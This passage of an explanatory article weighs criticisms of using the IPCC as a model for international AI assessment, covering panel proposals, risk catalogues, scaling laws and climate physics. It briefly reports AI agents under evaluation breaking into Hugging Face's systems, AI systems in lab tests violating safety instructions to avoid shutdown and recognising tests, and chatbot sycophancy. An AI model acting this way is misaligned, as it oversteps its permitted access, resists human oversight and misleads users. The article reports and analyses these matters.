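# Criticisms of the IPCC as a model for assessing artificial intelligence

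## What the IPCC does and how it became a model for AI

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations (UN) body that reviews climate research for governments. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and negotiators at UN climate conferences rely on its reports. Since 2018, politicians, technology executives and academics have called for a similar body on artificial intelligence (AI), usually called "an IPCC for AI". Two bodies partly inspired by the idea now publish reports. Critics doubt that a method developed for climate science suits a technology that private companies build and that changes every few months.

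### How the IPCC works

The IPCC produces scientific assessments, which are organised expert reviews of existing research for decision-makers. *What is the IPCC’s assessment style and what shaped it?* (Târziu, 2024) cites a count of more than 140 assessments since the late 1970s, most of which resemble one another only loosely. Some also include new research, as a 1986 report by the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment did.

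According to the IPCC (2024), it reviews published research and does not run climate models or take measurements. Its Sixth Assessment Report, completed in 2023, cites more than 66,000 sources. Authors give priority to peer-reviewed papers but may also use government and industry reports if they check the quality of that material themselves. They state how sure they are of each finding in a fixed vocabulary, which the IPCC calls calibrated language.

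The Panel itself consists of government representatives from 195 member countries (IPCC, 2024), who meet in plenary sessions to make the major decisions and elect a Bureau that advises them on scientific matters. Scientists write the reports in three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science of climate change. Working Group II covers its impacts, the vulnerability of people and ecosystems, and how they can adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, or ways to limit climate change. A separate task force writes the methods countries use to count their greenhouse gas emissions. Each full cycle takes five to seven years and produces a report from each working group and a Synthesis Report that combines them.

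Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the Bureau selects them. For the Seventh Assessment Report, now in preparation, the IPCC received 3,771 nominations and appointed 664 experts from 111 countries, just over half of them from developing countries and economies in transition. They work as volunteers, as do the outside reviewers, according to the InterAcademy Partnership (2025), a network of science academies.

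Much of the work is review. The authors write a First Order Draft, and any expert who registers may comment on it. They revise it into a Second Order Draft and add a first version of the Summary for Policymakers, a short account of the main findings. Experts and governments comment on both at the same time. After another revision, governments send written comments on the summary alone, and their delegates then approve it line by line in a plenary session. The IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments on the Sixth Assessment Report, of which about 131,000 came in the second round and fewer than 14,000 in the last, governments-only round. Authors must answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC publishes the comments and answers together. Each chapter also has at least two Review Editors, who, according to the IPCC's *Preparing Reports*, make sure that the authors have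 taken the comments into account.

The reports are meant to be "policy-relevant but not policy prescriptive". Authors may project how different levels of emissions would affect the climate and discuss what each possible response would imply, but they do not tell governments which response to choose. The founding mandate of 1988 was looser on this point, as one of the IPCC's three tasks was to "formulate response strategies".

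The mandate left nearly everything else open too. Neither parent agency specified what type of assessment it wanted, and Bert Bolin, the founding chairman, recalled that the leaders had to invent a procedure as they went along. At first they followed WMO rules when in doubt, and by March 1991 they had their own. Târziu argues that particular difficulties in climate science, more than the mandate, explain the resulting style of assessment. This is open to dispute, and two of the five scholars who reviewed the paper declined to approve it. But if the thesis is even partly right, the IPCC's way of working developed in response to the problems of one science, and anyone who applies it to another subject has to show that the problems are similar.

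### The proposals to copy it

Canada and France made the first serious attempt. On 7 June 2018 the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, announced that they wanted an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. They had its mandate ready for a conference of the G7, the group of seven large Western-aligned economies, that December, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The mandate, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, borrowed from the IPCC the idea of a global point of reference that shares research results and produces reports. Unlike the IPCC, the panel would write reports when its members asked for them and would include companies and civil society alongside scientists and governments. Its mission was also less neutral than the IPCC's, because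 it was meant to "support and guide the responsible adoption" of AI.

WIRED's *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI* reports that by January 2020 the plan had been renamed the Global Partnership on AI, and every G7 country except the United States had joined. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* lists the United States among the fifteen founding members at the launch later that year. In July 2024 the partnership joined forces with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that had already written a set of AI principles.

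A second wave of proposals followed in 2023, after chatbots had made AI a general political concern. In May, Joseph Bak-Coleman, James Mickens, Zeynep Tufekci and colleagues called in the journal *Nature* for an intergovernmental panel on emerging information technologies, a wider subject than AI. The Berkman Klein Center's *Create an IPCC-like body to harness benefits and combat harms* (2023) sets out their case for a panel that would synthesise the evidence, as the IPCC does. Government membership was central to the proposal, because a body representing UN member states could identify where technology companies disclose too little and push regulators to demand more. They also thought that countries could not negotiate without a clearer picture of what was happening.

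The Carnegie Council (2023), an ethics institute in New York, published a plan in July for a Global AI Observatory. The council too cited the IPCC and wanted the same close work with governments, but said an AI body would have to move "far faster and in more iterative ways".

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) described four kinds of international institution that AI might need. The eleven researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, modelled one of these, a Commission on Frontier AI, on the IPCC. It would convene experts from many countries to work towards agreement on the opportunities and risks of advanced systems. They argued that some risks may call for international action before any harm occurs, and that governments are unlikely to act together while experts disagree about where the technology is going. From the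 IPCC they took broad geographical representation and the rule about policy relevance, and they offered government approval of key documents as an option if legitimacy mattered most. They also looked to two other precedents, the intergovernmental platform on biodiversity (IPBES) and the panel that assesses the ozone layer under the Montreal Protocol.

Ho and colleagues also raised many of the objections to their own proposal. They noted that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors and drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was scarce. A commission might have to begin by stimulating the research it was meant to summarise, through workshops and published research agendas. They also worried that states would nominate experts who lacked the backing of an established discipline to help them resist political pressure. They considered the aim worthwhile, but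 thought the pace of change might call for advisory panels that were "less institutionalized and politically authoritative".

The version that got the most attention came from industry. *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023), an article in the *Financial Times*, proposed an International Panel on AI Safety two weeks before a summit on AI safety in Britain. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. They admired the IPCC because it does no primary research and makes no policy proposals, which they thought spared it conflicts of interest. They wanted computer scientists to staff and lead the new body, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". This fairly describes the people who write IPCC reports, but it omits the government delegates who commission the reports,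 agree their outlines and approve their summaries.

Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published a fuller outline by seven authors, including Suleyman, Schmidt and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) limited the panel to safety and security and left other questions to other forums. The panel would have international membership and stable funding of its own, but no regulatory power. Two of the design principles depart from the IPCC model, though the proposal does not acknowledge this. Where agreed measures of AI progress did not exist, the panel would help to produce them, which comes close to doing research. Under the heading "Impartial", the proposal also asked the panel to respect corporate intellectual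 property, so that companies would feel comfortable sharing detailed information. The IPCC depends much less on such goodwill because it works from published literature.

### The two bodies that now exist

At the British summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments mandated a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide variety of tasks. The result is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the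 experts had full discretion over the content.

The second body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN Panel. The UN General Assembly created it by consensus on 26 August 2025, through resolution 79/325. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for its 40 seats. The UN Secretary-General drew up a list, and the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, with no more than two of any nationality. The co-chairs, elected at the members' first meeting on 3 March, are Bengio, who also leads the first body, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

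According to the *FAQ* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, its members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose financial and professional interests. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military domain, and may not prescribe policy. They must submit a report to the UN every year, for presentation at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for governments and others. Between reports, they may issue thematic briefs. A UN secretariat assists them, but the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings.

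The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, five days before the Dialogue opened in Geneva. It covers seven domains, from trends in AI science to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The first thematic brief, published on 21 September 2026, covers an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), described the text as an advance unedited version, which the members hurried out for the week when world leaders meet in New York. The IPCC does not produce equivalent briefs on events only a few months old.

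### Function, structure and authority

People who ask for an IPCC for AI may be asking for any of three things. The first is the IPCC's function, which is to have experts regularly review existing research for governments, who then make the policy choices. The second is its structure, with member states in charge, working groups, hundreds of volunteer authors and several rounds of review. The third is its authority. Governments that disagree about climate policy still treat the IPCC's account of the science as common ground and use it in negotiations.

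Governments endorse each IPCC report after a dialogue with its authors, and the IPCC (2024) holds that this endorsement underpins the report's authority. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN, makes a similar argument from outside the IPCC. He argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such bodies depend on a fragile balance. Governments need assessments that take account of political realities, scientists need freedom from political influence, and institutions that lose the balance "lose authority and wither".

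Most of the AI proposals called for only some of the IPCC's function, structure and authority. Suleyman and Schmidt asked for the function and hoped for the authority, but did not want diplomats in the structure. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) advised the UN to run a slow process with deep involvement of member states, for the sake of political legitimacy, while a separate body wrote narrow annual assessments of the risks from advanced AI. It also warned against a purely scientist-led process under the UN, which might dilute the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that member states confer. The UN Panel looks a good deal like such a process, although the Assembly created it by consensus and appointed its members. So far, both AI bodies perform the IPCC's function but lack its structure, and it is too early to say how much authority either will acquire.

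The distinction matters because an objection to one of the three may not apply to the others. If a seven-year cycle is too slow for AI, that is a reason to reject the IPCC's timetable, but an annual review would still be possible. If AI researchers agree on very little, the problem is more serious, because a review of their work would have little common ground to report.

### The objections

Critics of the comparison rely on five differences between AI and climate change:

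- Scope. Climate change is one problem with many effects, whereas "AI risk" may be a label for many unrelated problems.
- Theory. Climate scientists can work from well-tested physics to projections, and AI researchers have no comparable theory of what a future system will do.
- Data. Much of the evidence about the climate is public, while developers, the companies that train AI models, hold much of the evidence about AI.
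- Speed. AI may change faster than a panel can write.
- Consensus. Climate scientists broadly agree on the main findings, and AI experts still dispute basic questions, including whether the technology could cause human extinction.

Governments approve the IPCC's findings, and the founders of any new panel can copy this feature or leave it out. Supporters of an AI panel disagree about whether to copy it.

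Most of the differences are real, but a difference weakens the analogy only if the IPCC's success depended on the feature that AI lacks. The IPCC does not pay its authors, for example, and a panel on AI might have to, but hardly anyone would say that the IPCC succeeded because its authors were unpaid. The speed of AI development is a more serious difference. If governments came to rely on IPCC reports partly because the main findings held good until the next report, a panel whose findings go out of date within months could follow every IPCC procedure and still not win the same trust.

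Judging the IPCC's success also requires defining it. Success could mean summarizing research accurately or influencing treaties, which is harder. Târziu credits the IPCC with underpinning both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. A feature of the IPCC that isn't needed to summarize research may still be needed to influence treaties.

When Aksel Wiin-Nielsen, then the head of the WMO, suggested a body like the IPCC in 1980, governments were funding more and more climate research, and he wanted "regular critical scientific appraisal" of it for policymakers. On this account, the IPCC arose because there was a great deal of research to read. Ho and colleagues proposed their commission when, they said, there was too little research, which they saw as a reason to give the new body an extra task. Whether they were right depends on whether the IPCC needed a large literature to succeed or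 whether that literature only prompted its creation.

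## Whether AI risks form one subject

Climate change affects harvests, insurance, fisheries and public health, and the people who study them have little training in common. The IPCC can still treat these effects as one subject because they all come from the same process. Critics of an "IPCC for AI" doubt that anything similar connects a biased hiring tool with a system that helps someone build a weapon. If nothing does, a panel on AI risks has no obvious way to decide what belongs in its report or to compare one risk with another.

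### One chain and one unit

Burning fuel, clearing forests and raising cattle release greenhouse gases, which build up in the air and change the planet's energy balance. The planet warms, and the warming brings droughts, floods and higher seas. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, describes a chain of cause and effect of this kind. Each step needs its own model and each model adds uncertainty, so scientists know much better how a tonne of gas changes the energy balance than how it changes a harvest.

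Greenhouse gases differ in how much heat they trap and how long they last. But near the start of the chain they all do the same thing, and this gives climate scientists a common unit. For each gas they calculate a global warming potential:

global warming potential = heat that one tonne of the gas traps over 100 years ÷ heat that one tonne of carbon dioxide traps over 100 years

Multiplying an emission by this number gives tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

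Methane, the main component of natural gas, lasts only about 12 years in the air on average, but on the IPCC's latest figures one tonne traps as much heat over a century as 27.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Most of it breaks down into carbon dioxide. When methane leaks from a gas pipeline, its carbon comes from underground and is new to the atmosphere, so the IPCC adds 1.9 tonnes, and each tonne leaked counts as 29.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Methane from cattle gets a factor of 27.0, because its carbon came from the air and the IPCC assumes that some of it never goes back. *Which methane GWP value do I use?* (Gillenwater and Benchimol, 2024), a guide for people who compile emissions accounts, calls that assumption unrealistic and recommends 27.9 for such methane.

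These decimals suggest more precision than the science has. The uncertainty is roughly 40% either way, so the leak could be equivalent to anywhere from about 19 to 41 tonnes of carbon dioxide. As Gillenwater and Benchimol point out, the choice of 100 years is also a matter of policy and ethics, and a 20-year period would make methane count for much more. Emission cuts with equal totals can also affect warming differently. In slides for a workshop on emission metrics, the IPCC compares a country that permanently cuts methane by 50 million tonnes a year with one that cuts 27 times as much carbon dioxide. After a century the two cuts have had similar effects, but the carbon dioxide cut does less to lower peak warming.

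Carbon dioxide equivalent is a unit for the causes of climate change. A government can use it to add up its emissions, but not to compare a dead coral reef with a failed harvest. Metrics of economic damage attempt something like that comparison, and the IPCC leaves them to a different working group. So when critics say that AI has no common unit, the fair comparison is with a measure of the causes of harm, because climate scientists have no simple measure of the harm itself either.

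### What the lists of AI risks contain

The fullest catalogue of AI risks is the AI Risk Repository, a public database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) count 1,725 risks from 74 publications in their paper *The AI Risk Repository*, updated in March 2026. In April 2024, they began searching a large index of academic papers and seven preprint servers for works that classify AI risks. These searches, a search through citations, and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 records. They screened 7,945 of them, stopping when software trained on their choices rated the rest as unlikely to be relevant. They then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended the other 31.

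From each publication they copied out the categories of risk, as far as possible word for word. They then took an existing classification and modified it until the risks fitted. The result has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

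These contain 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance on AI and environmental harm.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's total of 1,725 counts some risks many times, because each entry is a category from one source's list and many lists include the same dangers. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), the database grew from about 770 risks in August 2024 to more than 1,700 by December 2025. Most of that growth came from the team adding 31 publications. The 24 subdomains are a better guide to how varied the risks are, and a scientific panel could handle 24 topics.

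The 24 subdomains are different kinds of thing. "Competitive dynamics" (a race between developers or states) and "governance failure" are causes of harm, "lack of transparency" is a property of an AI system, and "decline in employment quality" is a harm. A comparable climate list would put weak treaties, the chemistry of coal and sea-level rise side by side. Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by cause, and no type predominates. They classed 42% of the entries as caused by an AI system, 38% as caused by human decisions, and the rest as caused by both or unclear. People who write such lists disagree about what the subject includes. Publications cover 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, with a range of 1 to 20. The database doesn't record how likely or how severe any risk is.

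### Three risks compared

Chatbots can damage the mental health of their users. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) connects the worst cases with sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. People prefer answers that agree with them, and companies train chatbots on people's preferences. The evidence comes from lawsuits, testimony to the US Congress and clinical research, including studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Psychiatrists and psychologists are the obvious people to assess this evidence. The remedies under discussion include age checks, limits on risky features for younger users, and tests of how a chatbot behaves over the course of an exchange.

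Job loss depends on what employers do with AI, and labour economists study it in employment records. The Panel cites a finding that employment fell by roughly 15%, in relative terms, among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The Panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different results under different institutions, although the American figure, which covers only young workers in exposed occupations, is hard to compare with the broader Danish data. The remedies it discusses are investment in skills, changes to how firms organise work, and stronger labour-market institutions, none of which involves altering an AI model.

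The third risk is that people lose control of AI agents, systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision. Computer scientists do most of the research, and much of the evidence is experimental. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown, and leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Since the summer of 2026 there has also been a case outside the laboratory, the break-in at Hugging Face. The remedies are largely technical, such as methods for inspecting what happens inside a model and forms of oversight that let a person step in, and a labour economist's figures would help little in judging whether they work.

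### The search for a common unit

Computing power is the most likely candidate for AI's equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide, because developers can count the calculations used to train a model, and more calculations have generally produced more capable models. However, computing power has no fixed relation to harm, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

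A regulator who tracked only computing power would miss some of what makes a model persuasive. The Panel's report to the United Nations cites experiments in which additional training after the main run made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and changes to its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. With such training, small open models can match the persuasiveness of the largest ones. The same ability can also be used for harm or protection. A model that finds flaws in software, for example, helps both attackers and the people who repair the flaws. The Panel concludes that evaluators have to examine a deployed system together with its tools, surroundings and users. Computing power does bear directly on one harm, the electricity that data centres use, which can already be measured in carbon dioxide equivalent.

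Researchers have also tried to put the harms on one scale. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the repository's 24 subdomains from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) over the five years to late 2030. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read each other's reasons and may change their answers. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. If organisations and governments carried on as before, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 subdomains. They gave the highest estimate, 21.5%, to dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design.

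This is the closest thing to a common measure of AI risk, but its weakness is how it converts between kinds of harm. If the top level of the scale is read as an exchange rate, it values a life at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that some experts concentrated on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The scale had no category for harm to AI systems themselves, so the team left AI welfare out of its main chart. Some risks also overlap, so an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under two headings. The study is good evidence of what these experts worry about most, but much weaker evidence of how much worse one risk is than another.

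The lack of a measure of AI risk is a practical problem for a panel that reports annually. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University asks, in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, how anyone can tell whether AI policy is working without comparing the level of risk from one year to the next. UN bodies make such comparisons for single problems. The system that monitors hunger, for instance, uses a five-level scale, and a high enough level can trigger intervention. An AI panel could do the same for each risk separately, with one series for harmful chatbot responses and another for the employment of young workers, but it would have to give up an overall total.

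### Disputes over scope

AI risks have no shared causal chain or unit of measurement to settle what belongs in an assessment, so the people who commission and write it have to negotiate its scope. The interim edition of the International AI Safety Report covered only the risks of general-purpose AI. It left out the benefits of AI, as well as facial recognition and the algorithms that choose what people see online, both of which already affect many people. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that Ireland's representative on the advisory panel published a brief dissent recording "concern that the general tone of the report is excessively negative". This was one representative among about thirty, and the complaint concerned tone, but a report that covers only risks can hardly avoid sounding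 negative.

Pouget and colleagues think both a narrow and a broad scope have drawbacks. A narrow report on advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing the economic gains, including China, France and many low-income countries. Without their support, the findings might not lead to much action. A broad report would take longer and give governments more to disagree about, and countries such as Britain and the United States might object that it diluted the discussion of risk. They propose splitting the work between two reports.

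The UN Panel has a broad remit, but the General Assembly excluded the military domain from it. The Panel interprets this exclusion to cover chemical and biological risks that concern the military. It could therefore assess the risk of a terrorist using an AI model to develop a pathogen, but not the risk of an army using the same model to do so. This boundary comes from diplomacy and has no basis in the science of AI.

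The Panel chose to discuss "some of the most pressing" opportunities and risks within its remit. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) object that the Panel never explained how it selected and ranked them. The five researchers, from the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, think the report gives most prominence to the newest models and to catastrophic risk, and covers the inequalities and everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They notice that this matches the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but say that readers cannot tell whether the order reflects a judgement about importance or only who was on the Panel.

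Their view of the balance is debatable, because the report has chapters on human rights, on culture and child safety, and on the economy. Their point about procedure holds either way, and Dignum's background gives it some extra weight, since she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. The comparison with the IPCC needs care, though, because carbon dioxide equivalent doesn't determine how many pages the IPCC gives to coral reefs. Governments settle that in the outline, so readers at least know who made the choice.

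Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, traces the dispute to the definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 still refers to systems "designed to operate" with some autonomy. The UN Panel mentions neither objectives nor design, and describes machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, calls the result "the system from nowhere". His example is the Panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy". In his account, companies strengthened this tendency by training their models on human ratings, and executives then released the models. He recommends the IPCC's work on attribution as a template because the IPCC repeatedly states that human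 activity causes global warming.

This matters for scope because a definition determines where the causal account begins. The IPCC's account begins with human activity. One that begins with "the system" leaves out the decisions that are easiest to regulate. Salvaggio is a little hard on the Panel, which also traces harm to "design and deployment decisions", in a sentence that he praises, and has a section on the few firms that build the leading models. The Panel also has a reason for its wording, because the risk of losing control concerns behaviour that nobody chose, which would be hard to describe under a definition in which every action served a designer's goal. But the European wording covers both human decisions and unchosen behaviour, because it mentions design and also allows for implicit objectives.

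### Replies to the objection

The IPCC is less unified than the objection suggests. Its three working groups draw on physics, ecology and economics, which have no method in common. The groups' subjects are linked by a causal chain, so a crop specialist can start from the warming that physicists project. For AI, the equivalent would be a projection of what future systems will be able to do. The interim International AI Safety Report moved some way towards this. It treated growing capabilities as a primary driver of risk, then reviewed particular risks and technical ways to reduce them.

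Organizing an assessment around AI capabilities suits cyberattacks and loss of control fairly well, since both become more serious as systems become more capable. It suits the economy less well. The UN Panel cites a survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters in which the great majority of the disagreement about AI's effect on productivity remained when participants considered the same scenario of AI progress. Climate impacts also depend on more than temperature, which is why the IPCC's Working Group II studies vulnerability and adaptation, so the difference is one of degree. But it is a large difference if a forecast of capabilities resolves so little of the economic uncertainty.

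A better reply is that many AI risks involve the same few models. By the Panel's count, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable models in 2025, those in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. Private firms made 91% of them. The three risks above also partly overlap, because the Panel lists both sycophancy and loss of control as failures of alignment, in which a system's behaviour departs from human goals and values. Research into how training produces unwanted behaviour could help with both. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed also assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers.

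However, a shared source is less useful for AI than for the climate. Cutting carbon dioxide reduces every harm that follows from it, whereas a safer chatbot can still replace a clerk. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which presents the same survey, notes that competition between companies, the replacement of workers and market concentration may be hard to address by changing AI models alone, and suggests competition policy and labour protections as well. A panel could use its knowledge of a few models to describe many risks, but it would need other experts to assess what to do about them.

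IPBES, the biodiversity platform, is the clearest evidence that an assessment can do without a common unit. It assesses the state of nature for governments, although there is no accepted rate for exchanging a hectare of rainforest for a hectare of tundra, or one species for another. Governments help decide the objectives and outline of each assessment, and working groups form and dissolve as the subject requires. That flexibility would suit AI, where the list of topics is still changing. Pouget and colleagues caution that bodies similar to the IPCC have not gained the same traction, but it is hard to say whether the lack of a common unit explains this in the case of IPBES, which is also much younger.

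The common unit for greenhouse gases has probably mattered more to treaties than to assessments. According to Gillenwater and Benchimol, the Kyoto Protocol fixed the 100-year period and specified which IPCC report countries had to take their conversion factors from, so that every government reported its emissions in the same terms. Negotiators could then set targets for a group of gases together. A panel could describe 24 kinds of AI risk well without giving negotiators a quantity to limit.

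## Climate physics and the lack of an equivalent theory for AI

Physicists can calculate how a tonne of carbon dioxide changes the planet's energy balance, which is why the tonne works as a unit. Critics of an "IPCC for AI" say that AI researchers can measure what today's systems do but have no equivalent theory for predicting a future system's abilities from its size or design, let alone the harm that might follow. If so, a panel's forecasts would be based mostly on opinion.

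### From carbon dioxide to warming

Climate scientists start from radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre. To calculate it in full, they track radiation through the atmosphere in fine bands of wavelength. For everyday use they have an approximation, which appears in the IPCC's *Working Group I* report of 2001:

radiative forcing = 5.35 × ln(C ÷ C₀)

C is the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air, C₀ is the concentration before the change, and ln is the natural logarithm. Researchers chose the constant 5.35 to match the full calculations, and the formula agrees with them to within 5%. When the concentration doubles, the forcing is 5.35 × ln 2, or about 3.7 watts per square metre. Because of the logarithm, every doubling adds the same amount, whether the air starts at 280 parts per million, the level before industrialisation, or at 560.

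The formula also works well for the real atmosphere. *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues, 2021) reports that the air held 410 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2019, 47% more than in 1750. For that rise, the formula gives 2.06 watts per square metre, compared with the IPCC's full estimate of 2.16 for the same period, with a range of 1.90 to 2.41.

The physics is settled in the sense that the IPCC has revised its numbers without having to reopen the question of whether carbon dioxide warms or cools the planet. In 1990 and 1995 it used 4.37 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The *Working Group I* report of 2001 cut this by 15%, mainly because the older formula had not properly accounted for temperature adjustment in the upper atmosphere. The 2021 figure is 3.93, give or take 0.47, and includes the quick responses of clouds, water vapour and vegetation.

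The next step leads from forcing to temperature. A planet that receives extra energy warms until it sends the same amount back to space, so scientists divide the forcing by the extra heat that the Earth loses for each degree of warming:

warming = radiative forcing ÷ extra heat lost per degree

The IPCC estimates from studies of individual processes that Earth loses an extra 1.16 watts per square metre for each degree of warming. Doubling carbon dioxide traps an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, so it would cause 3.93 ÷ 1.16, or about 3.4°C, of warming. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* explains that the gas alone would cause only about 1°C, and feedbacks cause the rest. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker surfaces that absorb more sunlight. Clouds also change, and they are the largest source of uncertainty. The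 range around 1.16 is 0.51 to 1.81, which gives warming of 2.2 to 7.7°C.

The IPCC narrows this range with independent evidence, such as the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past. Its best estimate of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is 3°C. It considers 2.5 to 4°C likely, which it defines as a chance of at least two in three, and 2 to 5°C very likely, which it defines as at least nine in ten.

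With a sensitivity in hand, a government can work backwards from a temperature to a concentration:

concentration = 280 × 2^(warming limit ÷ sensitivity)

For a limit of 2°C and a climate sensitivity of 3°C, the corresponding carbon dioxide concentration is about 445 parts per million. With a sensitivity of 2.5°C it is nearly 490, and with 4°C it is about 395, a level the atmosphere had already passed by 2019. The calculation is crude because it ignores other gases and the thousands of years the climate can take to reach equilibrium. But it gives negotiators an estimate and an idea of how wrong it could be.

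The independent evidence also lets assessors depart from the models' results. Many of the climate models available for the 2021 report had higher sensitivities than the evidence as a whole supported. Some of the most sensitive models fitted recent warming and ancient climates less well, so the IPCC's range for future warming is narrower than the spread of the models' projections.

### How far scaling laws go

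AI developers have one regularity that looks a little like the forcing formula. A scaling law relates the size of a training run to the model's loss, which for a language model measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text. Rosenfeld and colleagues found in 2020 that loss follows a power law in both the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the amount of training data. Kaplan and colleagues gave scaling laws their name soon afterwards, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). A simple version is:

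loss = floor + a × N^(−b)

N is the number of parameters or the amount of data. The loss has a floor because no model can predict text perfectly. If b were 0.1, a tenfold increase in N would remove about a fifth of the loss above the floor. Developers find a and b by fitting the curve to several small, cheap training runs, and can then estimate the result of an expensive one.

The next step, predicting abilities from loss, is the difficult one, and it corresponds to the step where climate scientists use climate sensitivity. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data on how well loss predicts performance on particular tasks. Some earlier work had found that, after a suitable transformation, performance follows a straight line as loss falls. The reanalysis found a close fit to such a line in only 39% of cases, and seemingly harmless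 changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely.

Performance does not always improve steadily as models get larger. For "emergent" abilities, small models all score about the same and larger ones suddenly improve. On other tasks larger models do worse, and on a few, performance falls and then recovers. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a better choice of metric removes some of this irregularity but not all of it.

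The same paper also has evidence on the other side. Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed in 2025 that loss corresponds to capability across changes in scale, architecture and other settings, as long as the models learn from the same data. So the relationship is more orderly than the 39% suggests. But this condition is hard to meet outside a laboratory, because a developer who wants a better model will usually also change the data. Developers also train models further after the main run, which can change the models' abilities considerably, as the persuasion experiments cited by the UN Panel showed. A forecaster would need to know those choices in advance.

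Even a perfect forecast of a model's abilities would not be enough to predict the harm it causes. The harm from a model that writes malicious software, for example, also depends on who uses it, against whom, and how good the defences are. Climate scientists face a similar problem when they predict harvests, but they can calculate global temperature before they reach it. AI researchers' calculations already break down at the step from loss to abilities.

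AI research "lacks widely accepted methods for long-term forecasting", according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website. Forecasters instead survey experts or extend trends, such as the growth in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Such a trend may hold for years, but without a theory, nobody can say under what conditions it would stop.

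### What risk modellers have not solved

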